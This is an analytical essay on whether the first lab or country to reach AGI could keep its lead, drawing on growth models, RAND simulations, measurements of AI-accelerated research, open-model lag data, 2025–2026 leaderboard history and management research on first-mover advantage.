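Reaching AGI first wins a decisive prize only if the lead lasts, and recent leads in AI have lasted a matter of months. A government would have little reason to take over the leading lab if rivals were about to catch up. A future lead could last longer in four ways. The leader's AI might improve itself, or it might improve through customers' use. The leader might also spend its profits on computing power that rivals can't afford, or use a temporary lead to block or overpower them.

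### Self-improvement

A lab whose AI does most of its research could improve faster than a rival that still relies on its staff, but faster progress does not by itself increase the time it takes the rival to catch up to the leader's current level. Suppose two labs follow the same path three months apart. If their models' capability doubles every six months, the leader's models are always 41 percent more capable. If AI research then speeds up until capability doubles every month, the leader's models become eight times as capable as the follower's, but the follower still reaches each level three months after the leader. To stay ahead for good, the leader must either improve in a way the follower cannot repeat or use its three months to stop the follower. If the easy improvements run out, the follower can also close the gap in capability while the leader slows down.

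### Learning from use, and reinvested profits

People who use an AI system show its developer which tasks matter to them and where the system fails. The developer can use what it learns to train a better model, which attracts more users. This loop favors the leader only if its customers teach it something that a rival's customers don't teach the rival. When several labs each have a large business, the biggest lab's extra customers may teach it little of use.

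Reinvested profits can widen a lead in a similar way, but a follower can spend investors' money instead. OpenAI's $122 billion funding round let it build without waiting for profits. Profits would protect a leader much better if investors stopped funding its rivals. Investors might do that if they became convinced that second place was worthless, in which case their belief in a decisive prize would be partly self-fulfilling.

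### Blocking or overpowering rivals

A lead could become permanent without growing further if the leader used it to end the contest. Bostrom calls a lead big enough for world domination a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes the fear that superintelligence might leave a nuclear power unable to retaliate, either by locating and destroying its submarines and mobile missile launchers or by building a missile defense that nothing gets through. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat these methods and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures. His objection is especially strong against a lead of a few months, which would leave little time to build and test the new weapons.

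Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by the researcher Tom Davidson, suggests several ways a company could hold rivals back without an army. A lab with far better AI might attract enough investment to buy most of the world's AI chips. It might also lobby for rules that favor it, make the government too dependent on its services to break it up, or sabotage its competitors with cyberattacks. Buying chips and lobbying are legal and already common in the industry. Sabotage would be a serious crime, and the government would have a strong reason to seize a lab caught doing it.

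### Dominance through faster growth

Davidson's main argument is that a country could become dominant without attacking anyone, by growing faster than the rest of the world until it produced more than 99 percent of all output. Ordinary growth doesn't produce such dominance. If the American economy is eight times as large as the British one and both grow at the same rate, the ratio stays the same.

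AGI could change that by letting a country turn output into labor. Output pays for more chips and robots, which do more work and produce more output. A bigger economy then grows at a faster *rate*, and the gap widens. Davidson illustrates this with the formula

output = starting output ÷ (1 − k × starting output × years),

where k is the strength of the feedback. Let k be 0.01, and let one country start with an output of 2 and another with 1. After 40 years the larger country produces 10 and the smaller about 1.7, a ratio of six to one. After 49 years they produce 100 and about 2, a ratio of 51 to one. The formula gives the larger country infinite output in year 50, so it can only describe the period before physical limits slow growth down.

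Trade makes dominance harder. Countries that trade freely grow together, so dominance depends on the size of the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if it cut itself off, the other three-quarters could outgrow it. To prevent that, it would need to start with more than half of world output. Forethought considers it possible for the United States to reach that share, because Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. A 25 percent share can't grow eightfold, but if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would pass 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

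No country can make everything it needs, and advanced chips depend on suppliers in many countries. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts everyone's output to a third. The leader would still have the same share of the total, and if its economy were doubling every year or faster, it might consider dominance well worth the loss. He is more convinced by the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to prevent copying. He also acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

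Members of a dominant bloc might also fear one another. If 51 people out of 100 can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Knowing this, some might refuse to join. Davidson thinks a shared ideology, or a single government ruling the whole bloc, could overcome that fear.

Even then, the lead might not be permanent, because followers could catch up once technology stopped advancing. Davidson argues that the leader could still keep its advantage by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. A country that produced 90 percent of world output could claim 90 percent of the solar system's resources and keep them after its technological lead had gone.

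### RAND's model of a lead that widens itself

Sytsma's model for RAND puts three of the four routes into equations, leaving out the use of force. It follows a leading economic bloc and a follower, and measures each gap between them as the logarithm of a ratio. A gap of 0 means the two are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. The gaps change each year as follows:

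change in technology gap = φ + λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap + ξ − hardware penalty

change in hardware gap = ψ + μ × income gap + λh × hardware gap

The technology gap is the difference in how good the blocs' AI is, the deployment gap is the difference in how widely they use it, and the hardware gap is the difference in how much equipment they have to run it. The symbols φ, ξ and ψ stand for the leader's initial head start, which fades. Each λ term is the effect of a gap on itself. A gap with a negative λ tends to close, and at −0.14 it halves in about five years. A positive λx represents self-improvement, because the technology gap then adds to its own growth.

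The remaining symbols connect the gaps to one another. β is how much a bloc learns from using AI, ρ is how strongly better technology increases use, and μ is how strongly higher income leads to more hardware. When the leader wants to use more AI than its hardware can run, it learns only from the AI it can run, and the hardware penalty applies. The penalty equals τ × (deployment gap − hardware gap), where τ is the severity of the shortage.

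Suppose there is no self-improvement and hardware is plentiful. The lead widens by itself if

β × ρ > λx × λz.

If both decay rates are −0.2, the threshold is −0.2 × −0.2 = 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.9, their product is 0.81, above the threshold. A leader that starts 10 percent ahead in both technology and deployment is then 21 percent ahead after one year, 47 percent ahead after two, and more than twice as far along as the follower after three. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, below the threshold, and the same lead shrinks to about 5 percent in seven years.

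A shortage of hardware changes the condition to

β × μ > λx × (λh + μ).

The leader must now spend income on equipment before it can learn from wider use. With β at 0.9 and both decay rates still at −0.2, μ must be higher than about 0.036, which on Sytsma's scale means spending roughly 3.6 percent of a bloc's output on AI infrastructure every year. World spending on cloud infrastructure was about 0.4 percent of output in late 2025. A lead could therefore become permanent through hardware only if spending were much higher or leads faded more slowly.

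### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The runs varied in how long the head start lasted and how quickly investment responded to it.

| Head start | Runs in which the gap closes | Hundredfold income gap in 20 years, fast investment | Hundredfold income gap in 20 years, slow investment |
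|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20–22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 20–21% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 20–22% | 62% | 58% |

The share of runs that converged stayed at about 20 percent however long the head start was, but a longer head start made extreme outcomes more common. In runs where the gap widened without becoming extreme, the leader was only about 30 percent richer on average after 20 years.

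Self-improvement was present in 96 percent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, but that figure partly reflects how the runs were set up. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of all runs assumed self-improvement from the start. Of those roughly 2,500 runs, 1,942 reached a hundredfold gap, or 78 percent. Of the roughly 1,500 runs without self-improvement, only 82 reached it, or about 5 percent, and more than half converged. The simulations are therefore good evidence that self-improvement matters a great deal in this model, but they are not evidence of how likely it is.

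The percentages are shares of the assumed ranges, not forecasts. Sytsma had no data for β or ρ and drew each evenly between 0 and 1, which puts their product above 0.04 about 83 percent of the time. Someone who thought AI developers learn little from customers would choose a lower range, and many more runs would converge.

Self-improvement also made a lead much harder to reverse. Sytsma tested a policy in which the follower restricted the leader's chips, supply chains and infrastructure once the leader was five times richer. The strongest version prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of cases without self-improvement, but only 12 percent with it.

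Even with self-improvement, reaching a hundredfold gap took about ten years on average. That is too slow to fit a scenario in which a lab becomes unbeatable overnight, although it could still describe a contest between countries. The model also assumes that AGI can fully replace human labor and that nobody loses control of it.

Applying the results to companies is harder still, because the model compares economic blocs. Its decay rates are based on measures such as how fast research loses its value and how fast smartphones spread, and they imply leads that take years to fade. Leads between AI labs have been much shorter. If a lab's lead in technology and deployment halves every six months, both decay rates are about −1.4 and the threshold rises to 1.9. The largest feedbacks Sytsma considered multiply to 1, so learning from customers could not by itself make the lead widen.

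### How much AI already speeds up AI research

Among assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46 percent without help in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of AI a day.

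Humans still stepped in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take four to eight hours, according to earlier figures covered by Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. All these numbers measure work done rather than progress. A lab that ran three times as many experiments might not advance three times as fast if it was short of chips or good ideas.

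METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the pace of progress at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's November assessment. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI doing research probably accounted for most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up.

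In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that much of the speed-up METR measured may be a one-time gain from reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good answers, rather than the start of a loop. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. AI agents were too weak then to have caused the increase. Anthropic's pace doubled in late 2025, possibly because it got the same gain from reinforcement learning a year later.

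A lab that doubles its pace can still lose its lead if a rival does the same a year later. OpenAI's faster progress put it ahead for a while, but Anthropic then sped up by a similar amount and caught up.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on OpenAI's own computer code. A second METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

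AI research assistants could have caused the sudden drop, but so could a backlog of ordinary human work. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that Brockman described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The next year should help to show which explanation is right, since self-improvement should continue after a backlog would have run out.

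Loss is only a partial measure of capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and cautioned that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Conversely, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader capability indices showed no break in trend to match the fall in OpenAI's loss. METR hypothesized in December that this gap may arise because models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

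In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), DeepMind's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but DeepMind credited more computing power and investment. The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains in an interview published on November 29. He may have been using the term loosely, or the lab may have seen something new since October. The October report is the more useful evidence because it includes measurements.

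AI is clearly doing a growing share of the research at these labs, and it has probably made at least some of them faster. But a permanent lead requires the leader to gain more from this than its followers do.

### What a lead of months would require

If a lab automates its research three months before anyone else and this doubles its speed, it will complete six months' worth of ordinary progress before its nearest rival automates too. That lead is useful, but much shorter than the three years in Amodei's comparison of swordsmen and Marines. To make three years' worth of progress in three months, the lab would have to work 12 times as fast as it did before automating. METR estimated that Anthropic's speedup was about twofold, or threefold at the upper end of the range.

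The lab would also have to keep its findings secret and turn better software into an advantage its rivals couldn't copy within a few months. Forethought measures what world domination would require in physical capital, such as factories, machines and robots. The rest of the world owns about $400 trillion of it. To overtake that, a company that acquired $1 trillion and had nine months before its rivals caught up would need its capital to double every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson originally expected capital to double about once a year after AGI, which would leave the company with less than $2 trillion after nine months. He later wrote that faster doubling was more plausible if AI had already been through an intelligence explosion. Overall, he thinks it is possible but unlikely that one company would outgrow the world.

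Governments would also have to let it happen, and they would have strong military reasons to step in once they noticed a private firm building industry on that scale. In a LessWrong discussion of the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a commenter who was more optimistic about the leader's chances thought that even a small nation could do it, but only with a head start of "Years definitely, months maybe" and no attack or very strong trade embargo.

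A firm needs a much smaller lead to take most of the industry's profit than to dominate the world. Staying three months ahead indefinitely, without widening the gap, would be enough as long as customers would pay far more for the best model than for one that was three months old.

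## What erodes a lead in AI

To stay even three months ahead, a lab has to learn faster than its rivals can copy it. Copying is usually cheaper than discovery, because a follower already knows that an idea works and can skip many of the failed experiments. That could save a lot of money. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, labs use most of their computing power for experiments.

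### Ideas, people and chips

Labs give away some ideas by publishing them and reveal others by releasing products, since rivals then know what is possible. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months, using limited public information. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and several labs had their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its version, R1, with about a tenth of the computing power used for o1, though the o1 figure is speculative.

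Researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs. Some have moved from OpenAI to Mistral, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. But staff also move toward the richest labs. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power, so hiring may help the leaders as much as it helps their followers.

Copying also takes time. A lab that understood a new method on the day of its release might still need three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, so copying has not spared them most of the research.

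It is hard for any one lab to keep a hardware advantage, because chipmakers such as Nvidia would rather sell to all of them. Labs even rent equipment to one another. In *Anthropic leapfrogs OpenAI with a record $965 billion valuation*, Nolan (2026) mentions a reported deal in which Anthropic pays its competitor xAI $1.25 billion a month for computing power through May 2029. Chinese labs have less access because of American export controls, although some can rent chips through cloud companies or smuggle them.

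### Training on a rival's answers

A follower can also learn from the leader's model through distillation, which means sending it many prompts and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Fast Company Middle East reported that someone had sent Google's Gemini more than 100,000 prompts, allegedly to learn what makes it work so well.

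Distillation transfers some abilities better than others. R1 scored 97.3 percent on a set of mathematics problems and 71.5 percent on a test of advanced science. A smaller model trained on R1's answers scored 94.3 and 62.1 percent. The smallest model tested scored 83.9 percent in mathematics but only 33.8 percent in science.

According to a guess in Epoch AI's essay, distillation lets a follower make do with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Distillation therefore helps explain how such companies stay close to the leaders, but probably would not be enough to put them ahead.

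### How far behind the open models are

Open-weight models are a useful measure of how quickly a lead fades, because anyone can test them and a leader's customers can switch to them. From January to late May 2026, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. An earlier study found an average lag of three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025.

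The four-month figure uses a lenient standard for when an open model has caught up with a closed one. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score and repeatedly recalculates it from random samples of the results. It counts an open model as caught up if that model beats the older closed model in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. If the open model's main score has to be higher, the lag grows to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart.

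More specialized tests show similar or longer lags. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models on hacking tasks, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists more recent results.

| What the test measured | Date | Lag of the best open model | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test | Epoch AI |
| Hacking | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
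| Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

AISI found that the lag in hacking was shorter than the 6 to 10 months for earlier models. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, tested the same open model, GLM-5.2, and judged it still significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

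In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the recent history of AI into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. The time has roughly halved with each era. Matching o1 took 8.5 months, and matching Claude Opus 4.5, which they use to mark the start of the current era, took 4.8 months.

This is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that the lag has grown slightly, because the leaders keep improving their models too. Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 in April 2026, but Anthropic had released the better Opus 4.7 four days earlier. Three eras are also too few to establish a trend.

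### Who led in 2025 and 2026

Among the richest labs, leads have been even shorter. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, combines several tests into an Intelligence Index. The table shows who led the index on selected dates, based on the firm's announcements, reports by The Decoder and an article from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Gemini 4 Carbon正式发布，哈基米重回世界第一* (2026). The firm revised the index several times, so scores from different dates are not always comparable.

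| Date | First place | Next among other labs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Google and OpenAI, level | | Artificial Analysis |
| Start of 2026 | OpenAI (50) | Anthropic (49), Google (48) | The Decoder |
| Early February 2026 | Anthropic | | The Decoder |
| Later in February 2026 | Google (57) | Anthropic (53) | The Decoder |
| September 1, 2026 | Anthropic (66) | OpenAI and xAI (61) | Artificial Analysis |
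| September 9, 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI (53) | | Artificial Analysis |
| October 27, 2026 | Anthropic (58) | OpenAI (57) | 凤凰网 |
| October 28, 2026 | Google (59) | Anthropic (58), OpenAI (57) | Artificial Analysis |
| November 18, 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI, then Google (61) | Artificial Analysis |

A lab can fall far behind and still recover, as Google did in 2026. It led in February, then went more than seven months without releasing a new closed model above its cheaper Flash class. By September its February model scored 30 on the revised index, while the leaders scored 53. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported on September 30 that Google's new model had also reached 53, and four weeks later Google was in first place. Few companies could have afforded that recovery, so it is better evidence about competition among the largest companies than about a startup's chances.

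Investors changed their minds about the leader just as quickly. They valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and OpenAI at $852 billion in March. By the end of May, Anthropic had passed OpenAI with a valuation of $965 billion. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $10 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May, and Cloutier and colleagues put it above $65 billion in August. OpenAI's offering documents are confidential, so it is harder to tell whether or when Anthropic passed it in revenue.

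### Checking the 2023 forecast

Anthropic predicted in a 2023 pitch deck that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead to catch. The forecast looks partly right if it was about a small group of leaders, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google held the top three places at the start of 2026 and again that November.

But other companies have come close to the leaders. Moonshot, for example, trailed them in 2025. Its top model that November scored about 146 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 153 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In the summer of 2026, The Decoder reported that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 had scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index. Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5 led with 61, but Kimi K3 was ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released in late May.

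xAI also did well for a company that did not exist when Anthropic wrote the deck. On September 1, its Grok 4.6 scored the same as OpenAI's best model at the time. It is weaker evidence against the forecast, though, because xAI already had a competitive model in 2025 and could count as one of the leaders.

The forecast was about "subsequent cycles" of training, which have only just begun, so it could still come true. For now, a lab that led in 2025 has an advantage over newcomers but no permanent lead over anyone who can afford to compete.

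### The AGI claims of September 2026

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 provides a second test case. Brockman called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes both and notes that neither man defined AGI or gave a test for it. Both had financial reasons to be enthusiastic, since Brockman owns a large stake in OpenAI and Nvidia sells AI chips.

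OpenAI's rivals did not lose ground after it released GPT-6 Astra. If Astra was AGI, and the first firm to reach AGI wins a decisive prize, they should have started to. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) rated Astra level with Anthropic's Fable on September 9, although Astra cost about 40 percent as much to run. Google matched Astra three weeks later. On October 28, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored two points higher than Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), though only selected users could try the new model. OpenAI released an improved Astra in November and still came second to Anthropic.

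Ten weeks is a short time to judge by, and OpenAI had a more capable internal model than Astra. Within days of the AGI claims, it disclosed that this model had produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. According to OpenAI, Astra then formalized and verified the result.

People who believe in a decisive prize can also reply that these claims were about the wrong milestone. In the self-improvement version of the belief, a lead becomes decisive only once AI can do AI research with little human help, and a system could be as capable as most workers well before that. Astra may not have been AGI by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's stricter definition, which requires matching the best humans in every field.

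This is a reasonable reply, but it makes reaching AGI first matter less than people usually imply when they talk about a race. It may also make the belief untestable, because believers can always move the decisive moment to the next milestone. Anthropic's November warning to investors is easier to test because it refers to a threshold for AI-driven research that the company had already set. If one lab crosses that threshold and its rivals still match its models a few months later, the belief will be much harder to defend.

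### Whether the first to reach AGI could dominate

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether any single milestone would be decisive. They imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels. Dominating rivals might require something like level 30 against level 15, whereas supporters of racing seem to assume that at some level, a one-level lead is enough. A lead of 15 levels is hard to build while others are copying the leader.

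A lead in AI may shrink because extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, making it more expensive to push the frontier forward than to catch up. Governments can also steal models. AI companies generally rate a 2 or 3 on a common five-level security scale, and only level 5 would protect them from a top-priority operation by a powerful state. A country that expected its rival to dominate it might sabotage or even bomb the rival's data centers.

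The last two reasons matter much more between countries than between companies. China might steal an American lab's model, but OpenAI could not do the same to Anthropic without committing a serious crime. Competition among American labs depends more on diminishing returns and legal copying.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise their payoff table to reflect these doubts and the dangers of racing. The payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 3, the same as when neither side races, so racing gains nothing if the rival holds back. The payoff when both race falls from 2 to 1, but this is still better than the 0 for holding back while the rival races, so fear that a rival is racing can still justify joining in. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that no rival is certain to race, and that racing makes others more likely to do so.

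Their reply about an intelligence explosion is less convincing. They accept that one could quickly open a large gap, but argue that it would also make people more likely to lose control of AI, in which case no one would hold the advantage. That is a good reason not to want to win this way, but it does not show that the followers would catch up, and a lab that trusts its own safety work could easily dismiss it.

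### Why the gap could still widen

Public comparisons leave out models that labs have not released. Cloutier and colleagues point out that OpenAI waited 218 days after it finished training GPT-4 to release it. They assume that Anthropic finished Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released the related Claude Fable 5. Anthropic first gave Mythos only to selected customers. Given these delays, a follower that matches a model six months after its release may be closer to ten months behind the leader's best work. But such delays are not new, and followers have unreleased models too. Keeping a model private prevents rivals from distilling it, but the lab forgoes the revenue it could have earned.

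Self-improvement could also make it harder for followers to catch up by imitation, because a delay of a few months leaves a larger gap in capability when research moves faster. Epoch AI's essay describes the current gains from AI research assistants as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and predicts that this will change within a few years. Followers will have AI assistants too, including those that leaders sell, so a leader would gain most by keeping its best assistants for itself.

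Cost is the more immediate obstacle. Frontier labs will soon have data centers that cost tens of billions of dollars each, and export controls make it harder for Chinese companies to keep up. Tang Jie, who runs Zhipu AI, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening". An established lab can also discourage a newcomer by cutting prices, or releasing an improved model it has held back, as soon as the newcomer becomes a threat. Rising costs could therefore leave only three or four firms at the front, competing for a very large market without any of them necessarily getting far ahead.

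Open models could also fall behind if their developers stop publishing them. Zuckerberg wrote an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward" in July 2024, but Meta has since moved toward closed models, though it plans to offer open versions eventually. Alibaba has shown signs of doing the same. Interconnects expects open models to remain in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep becoming useful for more valuable tasks.

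### Creating value and capturing it

Even a lab with a much better model would need time to turn it into economic dominance, because its customers have to change how they work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but its effects to arrive only as fast as people and organizations can adapt. If a bank needs a year to redesign its procedures around a new model, a three-month lead will be gone before the bank finishes. This argument is weaker when applied to AI research, since a lab can change its own procedures without waiting for customers. Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously, but do not assume that it ends in superintelligence.

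Graylin helped study 51 companies' uses of AI and found that the organization mattered more than the model. Productivity typically rose by 71 percent where AI agents asked people for help only with difficult cases, and by 30 percent where people had to approve the work. Most of those gains went to the companies using AI rather than to the labs that built it. But the study covered only successful projects, so it would have missed any that failed because the model was not good enough.

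Cisco, which made internet equipment, is Graylin's main example of a company that was right about a technology but still disappointed its investors. It became the world's most valuable company in March 2000, but then its shares fell by more than 85 percent. They did not regain their peak until December 2025, although the internet and Cisco's revenue both kept growing. This example supports the claim that investors can overpay for a leader more strongly than the claim that leaders lose their customers.

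The price a lab can charge depends on how much better its model is than the next best one. Suppose the best model saves an insurer $100 per claim, while a rival's model saves $90 and costs $5. The insurer nets $85 per claim with the rival's model, so the leader can charge at most $15. If the rival's model saved only $40 at the same price, the leader could charge up to $65.

Anthropic's revenue shows that a lab can earn a great deal even with rivals close behind. Graylin attributes much of it to a rush to try AI agents, and thinks customers have no loyalty. Some customers are willing to use alternatives. By August 2026, Fireworks, which runs open models for other businesses, was processing over 40 trillion tokens (small pieces of text) a day, twice the daily volume of OpenAI's service for developers at the end of March. Yet Cloutier and colleagues preferred Claude Fable 5 for their daily work,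 even though Kimi K3 had scored higher on their tests. They attributed this partly to the products Anthropic had built around the model, which a competitor cannot copy just by matching its scores.

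## What management research found about first movers

The idea that the first firm into a market keeps it is much older than the AI industry. In the 1970s and early 1980s, consultants and business schools treated it almost as a rule, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*. Researchers have since checked it against the histories of many products, from disposable diapers to computer chips, with much less encouraging results for pioneers.

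### How being first can help or hurt

In *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), the business professors Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery described three ways a pioneer can gain from its head start. It can stay ahead in technology through patents, secrecy or experience in making the product cheaply. It can take control of scarce resources, such as the best locations, before anyone else wants them. It can benefit from switching costs, which are what customers would lose by changing suppliers, such as the time their staff spent learning the product. In *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages* (1998), they gave more attention to network effects, which make a product more valuable to each user as more people use it. They now count these as a fourth source of advantage.

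Being first also has disadvantages. Followers can copy the product without paying for all the research behind it. The economist Edwin Mansfield found in 1981 that imitators could duplicate patented inventions for about 65 percent of the pioneer's costs, and did so within four years in 60 percent of cases. A change in technology can make the pioneer's experience worthless, as when Transitron kept making semiconductors from germanium while its competitors moved to silicon. Success can also make a firm slow to change, because a better product would take sales from the one it already has.

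In *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, a 2012 handbook chapter, Lieberman and Montgomery advise being suspicious of anyone who claims a first-mover advantage without naming the mechanism behind it. Many statements about winning the race to AGI would fail that test, although people who expect AI to improve itself do name one.

### What the early studies measured

The early evidence strongly favored pioneers. Much of it came from PIMS, a database built from surveys of businesses. William Robinson and Claes Fornell used it in 1985 to study 371 consumer goods businesses, and found average market shares of 29 percent for pioneers, 17 percent for early followers and 12 percent for late entrants. Robinson found a similar pattern in industrial goods three years later. Using a different database, Glen Urban and colleagues estimated in 1986 that the second brand to enter a market would get 71 percent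 of the first brand's share, and the third brand 58 percent.

In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) identified two serious flaws in this evidence. The databases contained only surviving firms, so the zero market share of a pioneer that went bankrupt never entered the average. The PIMS survey also let firms classify themselves, and asked only whether a business had been "one of the pioneers". About 52 percent said yes, including several competitors in the same market. Successful firms may have sincerely believed they were pioneers, since their staff could easily have forgotten a small company that failed decades earlier.

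Even in Robinson and Fornell's own data, the effect of being first disappeared once they accounted for product quality, price, advertising and the number of competitors. But a pioneer may have better products and fewer competitors because it was first, in which case accounting for those factors also removes part of the advantage.

### Golder and Tellis's history of 50 products

Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis looked for books and articles from the time when each product was new, so that firms that later disappeared would still be in the record. They found usable information in 450 articles and 125 books. In 1967, for example, the magazine *Financial World* called Howard Johnson's the "Pioneer in restaurant franchising", though most people today would guess that the pioneer was McDonald's.

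Golder and Tellis studied about 500 brands in 50 product categories, and defined the pioneer as the first firm to sell the product. In 14 categories, such as flour and soap, the records were too limited to identify the pioneer. The remaining 36 consisted of 17 fairly recent consumer products, 12 markets whose leaders had been stable for decades, and seven with famous pioneers. Including the last two groups should have made pioneers look more successful than they usually are.

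Golder and Tellis also recorded which firm led each market when sales began to grow quickly. The table compares the two kinds of firm.

| | First firm to sell the product | Leader during early growth |
|---|---|---|
| No longer sold under the same brand | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Led the market at the time of the study | 11% | 53% |

The early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, or five years for products first sold after the Second World War. Chux sold disposable diapers in 1950, 11 years before Pampers. MITS sold a personal computer in 1975, and IBM followed in 1981. The postwar pioneers typically led their markets for only five years, often before those markets became very large.

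Counting failed pioneers accounts for about half of the difference from the earlier studies. Pioneers that survived had an average market share of 19 percent, compared with 10 percent for all pioneers and roughly 30 percent in the surveys. Golder and Tellis attribute the rest of the difference mostly to mistakes about who came first. The early leaders' 28 percent share is close to the surveys' figure for pioneers, which suggests that many of the supposed pioneers were successful followers.

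However, the table's comparison is unfair to pioneers. Golder and Tellis picked the early leaders because they had succeeded, and a firm that decides to wait cannot know whether it will become one. Lieberman and Montgomery cite several studies in which most firms that entered a market eventually failed, so the pioneers' failure rate of 47 percent may be no worse than average.

Lieberman and Montgomery also question how Golder and Tellis defined a market. Golder and Tellis counted 3M as the pioneer in copying machines because it sold a copier in 1950, nine years before Xerox. But 3M's copier needed specially coated paper, so Xerox could reasonably claim to have pioneered the plain-paper copier. Definitions of AGI also differ, so two firms could both claim to be first, but customers would probably ignore the dispute and buy whichever system worked better for them.

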